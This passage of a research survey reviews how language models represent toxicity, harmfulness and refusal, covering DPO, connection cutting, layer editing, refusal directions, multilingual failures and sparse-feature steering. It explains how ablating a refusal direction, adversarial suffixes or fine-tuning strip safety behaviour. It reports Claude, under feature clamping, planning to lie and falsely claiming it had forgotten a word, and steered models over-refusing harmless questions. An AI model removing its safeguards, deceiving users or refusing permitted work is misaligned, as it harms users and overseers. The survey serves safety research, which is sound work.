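- Neurons with vectors that point towards toxicity and with negative activations, which DPO made more negative.
- Neurons with vectors that point away from toxicity and with positive activations, which DPO raised.
- Neurons with vectors that point away from toxicity and with negative activations, which DPO also raised. A negative activation reverses the vector, so these neurons had been adding to toxicity.

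In the three larger models, each group held between 20% and 30% of these neurons. In GPT-2 medium, the two groups with negative activations held 90% of them. The four groups together included only 52% to 58% of the MLP neurons, and most of the others moved towards toxicity. DPO's effect is therefore what remains after large opposing changes mostly cancel out.

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction in Llama and Gemma. The test is biased towards the explanation, though, because Yang and colleagues chose neurons that had moved away from toxicity, so patching them copied only DPO's helpful changes.

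Their second test used nothing from the DPO-trained models. They took the 55% of neurons most strongly aligned with or against the probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, but the models' output overlapped less with real Wikipedia passages than it did after DPO. Small changes across much of the network are evidently enough to suppress toxicity, which makes it plausible that DPO works this way.

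The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the team used three directions for GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another, so the grouping no longer worked.

The two studies disagree about how the suppression works, but both found that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place. In all four models, the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their versions before DPO. Yang and colleagues add that suppression spread so thinly may be fragile, since a disturbance anywhere in the network could undo part of it.

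### Cutting connections

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and cuts connections between components while the model runs. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so an experimenter can remove one of those outputs from one component's input and leave it in place for all the others. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) counted 11,611 such connections in GPT-2 Small. They gave each connection a strength between 1 (intact) and 0 (cut), then trained these strengths to keep the loss low on ordinary web text and raise it on highly toxic posts from the forum 4chan, with a penalty for every cut.

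The search selected 12 connections. Cutting them lowered the average toxicity of continuations of toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.328. For the prompts that had produced the worst output, the score fell from 0.944 to 0.567. The loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280. A second version, which replaced 84 connections with their average values, lowered the two scores further, to 0.280 and 0.441, with no rise in loss.

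Ordinary fine-tuning towards the same goal reduced toxicity much more than the 12 cuts did, to an average score of 0.009. But it raised the loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text from 4.617 to 7.402, while the cuts raised it only to 4.623. The model with the cuts would therefore better serve a user who quotes an insult and asks a sensible question about it.

Li and colleagues define removing a behaviour as producing a high loss on examples of it. The cuts did not meet that standard, since the loss on toxic text was 4.954 before editing, 5.027 after 12 cuts and 4.895 after 84. The edited model wrote less toxic text but could still predict it about as well as before. The experiment therefore shows suppression with few side effects, though it lacks a comparison with 12 connections cut at random.

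### Editing one layer

Lee and colleagues had asked what would happen if training changed only the weights that produce the unwanted output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this approach in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. In 2026, other researchers pruned the weights that produce harmful answers. Wang and colleagues use "toxic" more broadly, to include answers to dangerous questions. Their benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions with 48 jailbreak prompts.

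Fact-editing methods such as ROME need a subject, like the Space Needle, to tell them where to edit. A harmful request may have no clear subject. Wang's method, DINM (detoxifying with intraoperative neural monitoring), starts from one attack with a safe and an unsafe response:

1. Run the model on both responses and find the layer where their activations differ most.
2. Retrain only the second MLP weight matrix in that layer, for a few steps, to make the safe response more likely.
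3. Meanwhile, penalise any change in the model's response to an ordinary question.

DINM also adds a sentence to every prompt telling the model to give the right response to reasonable requests. Across four kinds of test that differed from the editing example, the average share of safe responses rose from 43.51% to 86.74% in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% in Mistral 7B.

Part of this gain came from the added sentence. On a slightly broader average that includes the attack used for editing, Mistral scored about 46% originally, 72% with the sentence alone and 97% with the full method. Editing a randomly chosen layer instead gave 68%, which is worse than adding the sentence without editing. In Llama, a random layer gave 80%, compared with 89% for the chosen one. Hase and colleagues' results on factual editing show why this comparison with a random layer is needed, and here the choice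 of layer did matter, at least in Mistral.

Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with DPO and ordinary fine-tuning inside Mistral, using a probe to score the toxicity of the weights. DPO and fine-tuning left the toxicity of the chosen layer's matrix almost unchanged but shifted the activations entering it, much as Lee had found. DINM reduced the toxicity of the matrix by 2.72% and left those activations unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases toxic regions while DPO bypasses them, but they call this mechanism hypothetical.

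The evidence for erasure is weak. DINM changes nothing before the edited matrix, so the activations entering it cannot change. The 2.72% reduction is also small compared with the rise of almost 50 percentage points in safe responses, which suggests that the probe did not detect most of the edit's effect. None of the benchmark's measures tests whether the harmful behaviour returns after retraining.

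Edited models also sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court, and tended to repeat themselves. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that this repetition could account for much of the apparent success, because an answer like "Car. Car. Car. Car." passes a safety classifier. They applied DINM to six models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and counted repetitive answers separately. With a strong edit, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2 7B gave safe answers without noticeable degeneration. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses.

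Dong and colleagues also edited the same model to correct ten unsafe behaviours one after another, as a developer would have to do in practice. The number of failures fell steadily only in Llama 2. Edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to other languages, again with Qwen2 as the main exception. These tests were small, with 50 or 100 items for most questions and ten for the sequential edits, but they make it hard to interpret DINM's original scores as evidence that it erased toxicity.

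### Newer models

The neuron-level measurements come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer broader but less direct evidence on whether later training removes what a model learned in pretraining, its first and longest phase of training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews studies in which a little further training undid safety training. It also cites a theoretical argument by Ji and colleagues that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. One reason may be that safety training is smaller in scale than pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) notes that safety training uses comparatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly, which fits the tiny changes that Lee and Yang measured.

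Later training can also bypass safety mechanisms without removing them. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found that models that had become less safe after reasoning training still had their earlier safety mechanisms, which certain prompts partly reactivated. In the R1 family of reasoning models, removing components linked to reasoning fully restored safety. The paper reports similar masking in models trained for other specialised tasks. If this is right, later training commonly bypasses existing abilities, whether they are harmful or protective.

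*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, contrasts safety fine-tuning, which it describes as a "wrapper" over existing capabilities, with filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. It reports that 6.9-billion-parameter models made safer during pretraining resisted malicious fine-tuning through 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Filtering requires control over pretraining, however, and a model without the knowledge may still be able to look it up online.

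## 2023–2026: how models represent harmful requests and refusal

A chat model must refuse some requests as well as avoid toxic language. Neurons that promote swear words cannot explain which requests it refuses, because offensive or alarming words are not a reliable sign that a request is dangerous. Researchers therefore looked for directions in the model's activations that represent harmfulness or refusal as a whole.

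Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Representation Engineering* for studying a model's representations instead of its circuits. Identifying circuits takes a lot of manual work, and they doubted that circuits could explain a whole network even in principle, since earlier experiments had removed entire layers from networks with surprisingly little effect. They adopted an approach from cognitive neuroscience that explains thought through patterns of activity across populations of neurons rather than connections among individual neurons. Representation engineering consists of *reading*, which finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, and *control*, which changes the activations along that direction.

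In the basic reading method of Zou and colleagues, the researcher writes prompts that bring out a concept, records the activations and fits a linear model to them. For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher asks the model how truthful a passage is. For a behaviour such as lying, the researcher compares a prompt that calls for lying with one that does not. The method needs no labels by default. Zou and colleagues used representation engineering to make models more honest, which raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. They also applied it to harmlessness, power-seeking, bias and emotion.

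### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues found a single difference-of-means direction that controlled refusal in each of the 13 open chat models they tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so it was sufficient to induce refusal. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction was also necessary for refusal under the tested conditions, since ablating it stopped the models from refusing, as described earlier.

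Removing the direction barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Only TruthfulQA fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The refusal mechanism created by safety training was thus nearly separate from the models' other abilities, and Arditi and colleagues concluded that such training is brittle when outsiders have access to the weights.

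The direction did not account for every refusal. In the Llama 2 models, the default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) still prevented most harmful answers after the edit, while in the Qwen models it made little difference. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment and lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68% to 20%. It also found that the representations of harmless requests a model wrongly refuses lie among those of requests it accepts, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests does not explain over-refusal.

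Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and did not establish what it represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger", in which case removing it would stop the model from detecting the danger, or it might represent only the decision to refuse.

### Several directions that form a cone

The difference-of-means method gives one direction at each layer and token position, so it cannot show how many other directions would have the same effect. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for directions that met two requirements. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing the answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the optimised direction caused a drop in TruthfulQA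 scores that was about 40% smaller on average than the drop from removing the difference-of-means direction.

They then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A refusal cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the basis vectors bᵢ are perpendicular to each other. With three basis vectors, the cone has the shape of the space in the corner of a room. The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction could work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and tested their effect. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as dimensions were added. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this decline was slower in larger models, possibly because their residual streams have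 more room for perpendicular directions (5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

A cone of refusal directions is compatible with the earlier experiments. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but they did not show that it is the only one.

Perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, removing v from an activation x leaves the component along r unchanged:

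r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

This holds only at the point of the edit. Later layers are nonlinear, so removing v may cause them to write less of r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the difference-of-means direction or an optimised direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this standard and still affected refusal more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one, while combining difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. They took this as evidence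 that refusal has several distinct mechanisms.

Optimisation can also find directions that control the output but play little part in how the model processes ordinary requests. The team showed that specially optimised text can suppress one of the independent directions, which means inputs can affect it, but not that everyday refusals depend on it. The team also optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which it had generated with the difference-of-means direction, and lists this as a limitation.

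*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of requests that are too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. However, removing directions revealed further refusal components, so no single direction accounts for all refusals.

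### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the refusal direction means in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. Chat software adds a few special tokens, called template tokens, after the user's request to mark where the model's reply begins. Earlier work had mostly read activations at the last of these tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal depended partly on the template tokens, which suggested that the refusal forms only after the model has processed the request. They therefore compared activations at the last template token with those at the last token of the request.

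Most harmful requests lead to refusal and most harmless ones do not, so ordinary examples cannot separate the two concepts. The team used the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" At each position, they computed a score for an activation h:

s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)

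A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful group. At the last request token, accepted harmful requests had positive scores on average and refused harmless ones had negative scores, so the activations followed harmfulness. At the last template token, the pattern reversed and the activations followed the model's decision, though in Llama 2 this appeared only in later layers. The team also tested neighbouring positions, but the last request token was the only one where the scores of both groups matched their harmfulness in all three models.

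They then computed a difference-of-means direction at each position. The *harmfulness direction* from the last request token and the *refusal direction* from the last template token had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate at the best layer was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

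Because both directions can cause refusal, the team built a *reply inversion task* in which a harmful request calls for an affirmative answer. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is therefore both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word associated with refusal. In the table, a plus sign means the team added the direction, and a minus sign means they subtracted it. The answers shown are typical for Qwen2.

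| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | + gives "Certainly" | + leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | − gives "No" | − leaves "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction turned "No" into "Certainly", which would not have happened if the direction merely made the model more likely to decline. The experiment is thus good evidence that this direction affects how the model assesses a request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the assessment, because adding that direction also directly makes the word "No" more likely, which could hide a change. The two edits also differed in where they were applied. The team added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but had to apply the refusal direction to the whole input because it otherwise had almost no effect.

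Harmfulness directions also varied more by topic than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to all the test requests in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction for all categories did so for 52%.

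Later studies broadly support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model. But in its panel of four models, refusal appeared to depend on harmfulness in only two. In a third it depended on broader moral content, and the fourth was unclear. One of the paper's steering results did not hold up when compared with a random direction of the same length. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families, with the largest gap between the two directions in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harmfulness stayed easier to separate than refusal when an attacker spread a harmful request over several turns.

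Reading harmfulness at the last token of a request has a weakness, because the activation there also depends on which token it is. If harmful examples end in a full stop more often, part of the measured direction may represent punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of the last token explained prompts' scores along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. After a correction for the last token, the same prompts still scored similarly in models trained with the same recipe (mean correlation 0.74 across 21 recipes), so the direction represents more than the last token's identity. The reply inversion task is also evidence against a pure punctuation effect, since punctuation alone would hardly change a model's answer about whether a request could cause harm.

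### Detecting harmful requests that a model accepts

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, a monitor could flag a dangerous request even when the model answers it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score stayed high, although jailbreaks based on persuasion sometimes lowered both. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal, strongly suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. They contrasted this with Zou and colleagues' finding that such suffixes barely affected the representation of harmfulness. Both results can be true if one team measured refusal and the other measured harmfulness.

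Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector, Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers and flags a request if the average is positive. They built it from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to recognise unsafe content. The table shows the percentage of requests each detector classified correctly.

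| Chat model | Accepted harmful requests: Latent Guard | Accepted harmful requests: Llama Guard 3 | Refused harmless requests: Latent Guard | Refused harmless requests: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9 | 45.5 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3 | 37.3 | 78.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6 | 59.4 | 91.6 | 50.0 |

Latent Guard worked well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. It was less reliable on harmful requests that the models had accepted, missing about 41% of them in Llama 3 and 45% in Qwen2. In many such cases, the model's activations at the last request token were closer to those for harmless requests, so the model had failed to represent the request as harmful as well as failing to refuse it.

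The detector's accuracy also depended on the examples used to build it. On a set of harmful texts from OpenAI, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught between 20% and 53% per category. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the relevant category raised this to between 83% and 96%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, the Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe messages but correctly passed only 35.3% of safe ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to differences between the test data and the examples used to build the detector.

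Latent Guard was more robust to changes in the model itself. Its harmfulness scores for harmful requests stayed almost the same after further training had taught a model to accept them. A refusal direction also remained, and adding it still made the model refuse, although slightly less effectively. Like the toxic neurons in GPT-2, the representation remained after retraining, but in this case it was useful for safety. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a narrow form of retraining.

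### Tests in other languages

Models often answer harmful requests in languages with little training data, even though they refuse the same requests in English. They might fail to detect the harm, or detect it but still not refuse. Three studies from 2026 investigated which of these happens.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by each language's share of a large collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group, which included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

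The team then computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. However, the level of the scores differed between languages. For example, suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5, and harmful and harmless requests average 8 and 2 in English but 4 and −1 in Swahili. The direction may separate harmful from harmless requests equally well in both languages, but the model will refuse far fewer harmful requests in Swahili.

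Adding the harmfulness direction restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed more of it. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier on directions from several high-resource languages and set its threshold with up to 32 examples per class from the target language. They then added the direction for requests classified as harmful and removed it for those classified as harmless. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, while two existing steering methods produced gaps of 33.6 and 6.8 points. The models still failed to refuse some harmful requests after the edit, so low scores did not explain every failure.

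Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reached a different conclusion for the hardest languages. They divided 18 languages into four tiers and translated 385 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with each pair matched in structure and length. Classifiers trained to detect harm reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in the first three tiers. In the fourth, they approached chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The team also fitted a refusal cone in each model. Only its first direction separated harmful from harmless requests across languages, and even that direction had almost no effect in the fourth tier.

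Ifebi and colleagues classified most failures as mixed, meaning that the harm and refusal signals were both too weak. A few failures in the fourth tier originated in harm detection, and none affected refusal alone. The researchers describe the refusal mechanism as intact but receiving too little input.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages. They used 100 matched pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In a middle layer, the average cosine similarity between the harm directions for English and the Indian languages was 0.90, and the average among the Indian languages was 0.95. A probe at the same layer identified the language of a prompt 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% near the start of the model (chance was 17%).

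The vectors in Sarvam pointed in similar directions, but the English vector had a length of 37.4 and the others had lengths of 22 to 25, which resembles the downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found. In every layer, the harm direction was almost perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanied refusal. Adding the harm direction throughout the model's response restored refusal for 65% of the harmful requests it had answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length. Unlike in Arditi's models, the direction taken from refusals did not reliably cause refusal. Kompella and Mahajan trace the refusal to components in later layers.

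Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages and models. Sarvam was built for the languages in its test, so its cosine of 0.90 is weak evidence about Yoruba in a model with hardly any Yoruba training data. The studies also use different measures. Ifebi and colleagues compared classifier weights across languages and found angles of 40 to 65 degrees between English and the other first-tier languages, even though the models mostly refused harmful requests in those languages. A cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. But these angles are not directly comparable, because classifier weights, unlike differences between averages, also adjust for other variation in the activations. Two classifiers can both work well and still have weights that point in quite different directions.

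The results conflict most clearly for Yoruba, which two of the studies tested in the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Aziz and colleagues used separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts, so differences in topic or style could have raised their AUC. The matched pairs in *Minionese* largely remove these differences, but they depend on the translation preserving the few words that make one request harmful. Aziz and colleagues also chose a middle layer where removing the harm direction had reduced refusal most, whereas the classifiers in *Minionese* failed in late layers. The *Minionese* classifiers read the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly information about refusal. A model that accepts a harmful request in Yoruba might therefore carry information about the harm at an earlier token that these classifiers missed.

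Measuring both sets of prompts at the same layers and token positions would settle much of this. The answer affects which repair is possible. If the harm signal is weak, developers can amplify it or lower the threshold for refusal. If it is missing, as Ifebi and colleagues argue for the fourth tier, the model first has to learn to recognise harmful requests in that language.

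## 2024–2026: sparse features for unsafe behaviour and how well they support edits

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, so they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, including some behind unsafe behaviour. By 2024, researchers had trained them on a commercial model. Researchers have since argued over whether SAE features are better for detecting and changing behaviour than methods that need less compute.

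### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder, which converts an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f keeps every strength at or above zero. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain, z often has at least 32 times as many entries as h, but only a few are above zero on any input. Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of feature i. A common training loss is

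‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. The second term includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

The penalty also makes the SAE record feature values that are too small. Suppose an SAE has one feature, with a direction of length one, and an activation extends a distance a along it. The SAE records the value z that minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, it records a signal of 3 as 2.5 and a signal of 0.4 as zero. Some newer SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. Whatever the SAE misses ends up in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which has no labels.

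Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is a hypothesis. High average scores for interpretability do not confirm it, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also do well on common metrics. A better test is to clamp the feature to a chosen strength c and observe the output:

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Setting c to zero removes only what the SAE attributes to that feature. Directional ablation would remove the activation's whole component along dᵢ, including parts that the SAE assigns to other features or to its reconstruction error.

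### Safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

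The team found features that responded to security flaws in code, racist language, flattery, secrecy and biological weapons. Many were abstract. For example, a feature for insecure code also responded to pictures of people bypassing security warnings, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text.

Clamping some of these features far above their normal range changed what Claude wrote. Raising the insecure-code feature made it introduce a memory error into a program it would otherwise have completed safely. Raising a flattery feature made it praise a user extravagantly for inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses". A secrecy feature led it to plan, in a hidden scratchpad, to lie to the user. A feature for hatred and slurs made it alternate between racist abuse and condemnation of its own racism, which suggests that the edit left its tendency to condemn racism at least partly intact.

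In one experiment, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely claimed that it had. Increasing the activation of a feature linked to internal conflict made Claude admit that it could not deliberately forget something in the conversation.

These results are good evidence that the features can cause the behaviours, but weaker evidence that they normally do, because the clamped values were often far outside the features' normal range. Templeton and colleagues also warned against reading too much into the mere existence of a deception feature. A model needs some representation of deception to understand a novel or recognise a scam.

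Anthropic demonstrated the method publicly with a harmless example, briefly releasing a version of Claude with a Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Timothy B. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, described how this version brought the bridge into every answer. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its map of features could not explain all of the model's computation and did not by itself show that safety had improved.

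In a follow-up study of side effects, *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) adjusted 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and measured social bias and general ability. Moderate changes could shift bias with little loss of ability, but larger ones damaged the model. Some features affected things their names did not suggest. For instance, strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the model's age bias. The texts that activate a feature therefore do not fully predict what editing it will do.

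### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A circuit of features can show which ones matter for a particular output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such circuits from SAEs at many points in a model. The weight of each feature is the estimated change in some measure m of the output when an experimenter sets the feature to zero. Testing every feature separately would require a separate run of the model for each one. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient, which describes how quickly m changes with the feature:

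effect of removing feature i ≈ −zᵢ × ∂m/∂zᵢ

If a feature has strength 2 and the gradient is 0.3, removing it should lower m by about 0.6. The actual change may differ because m need not vary linearly with the feature's strength.

The team used these circuits in an editing method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed using gender alone. The team then found 67 features that influenced the classifier's decisions. A person read the texts that activated these features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, most of them because they concerned gender. The team set those 55 to zero.

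The table shows the results on balanced data. Agreement with gender is the percentage of biographies for which the classifier's answer matched the gender stereotype, where 50% means no relationship. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
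| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data without using any balanced data. The linear erasure methods LEACE and INLP could not have solved this problem with the same labels, because the gender and profession labels are identical in the biased data, so linearly erasing one also erases the other. SHIFT got the missing information from human judgement. Removing neurons instead of features was much less effective, with a profession accuracy of 75.5%, even though the team used balanced data to choose the neurons.

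The edited classifier relies less on gender, but the experiment does not test whether a new classifier trained on gender labels could still read gender from the edited activations. Gonen and Goldberg ran that kind of test on debiased word vectors. The method also depends on a reviewer who can recognise which features are irrelevant, which is easier for gendered pronouns than for deception.

### Erasing private facts

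Features belong to the SAE, not the language model, so turning a feature edit into a permanent weight edit takes an extra step. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) attempted this with private information. They first compared features and neurons in two Gemma 2 models by switching off those most active on a fact and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In the 2B model, it fell by 85% when they switched off features from the residual stream after the MLP, and by 45% when they switched off neurons. Switching off one such feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as switching off one neuron.

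For the erasure test, the team invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, and trained the models on them. Their method, FeatureErase, then works in four steps:

1. Find the features that are strongly active on the private facts.
2. Use the SAE's weights to convert each feature back into a pattern over the MLP's neurons.
3. Keep the neurons where this pattern is strongest.
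4. Set the corresponding positions in the MLP's second weight matrix to zero.

The neuron-based method deletes every outgoing weight of a chosen neuron, while FeatureErase deletes only selected weights. The figures below are proportions, and higher is better.

| Measure | 2B: features | 2B: neurons | 9B: features | 9B: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to reveal the private fact | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
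| Still fails when the question is reworded | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The second row matters most for privacy. After the neuron edit, rewording a question recovered most of the facts, while the feature edit worked almost as well on reworded questions as on the original ones. The feature edit also changed perplexity only about a third as much as the neuron edit did.

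However, the 2B model still answered 40% of unrelated questions incorrectly after the feature edit. Unless it already failed many of them before the edit, the edit also damaged a lot of unrelated knowledge. The neuron edit, used as a baseline, was even weaker, since the model then failed unrelated questions more often than private ones. Chen and colleagues call their way of mapping features to weights suboptimal. They did not retrain the edited models to see whether the facts came back, and facts added in a short round of training may be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. The results favour features over neurons as a guide to editing, but do not show whether the edit removed the facts.

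### How specific dangers lead to a general refusal

The editing studies choose features one by one, whereas attribution graphs show how features affect each other on a single prompt. The graphs use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so their features can stand in for the MLP. If researchers freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers at their values for that prompt, each feature's input becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features. Researchers can then compute each contribution exactly and draw it as an edge in the graph.

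Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for an advertisement recommending cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. Features for the danger of mixing these chemicals fed into features for harmful requests in general, which fed into features for refusal. When the team suppressed the features for this danger, the harmful-request and refusal features also weakened.

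Other harmful requests activated the same general features through different specific ones. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about particular dangers in pretraining, and that later training connects these to a general category of harmful requests and then to refusal. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied by topic much more than refusal directions did. It also means that the model could be edited in several places, and that editing the general features would affect many more kinds of request than editing the features for one danger.

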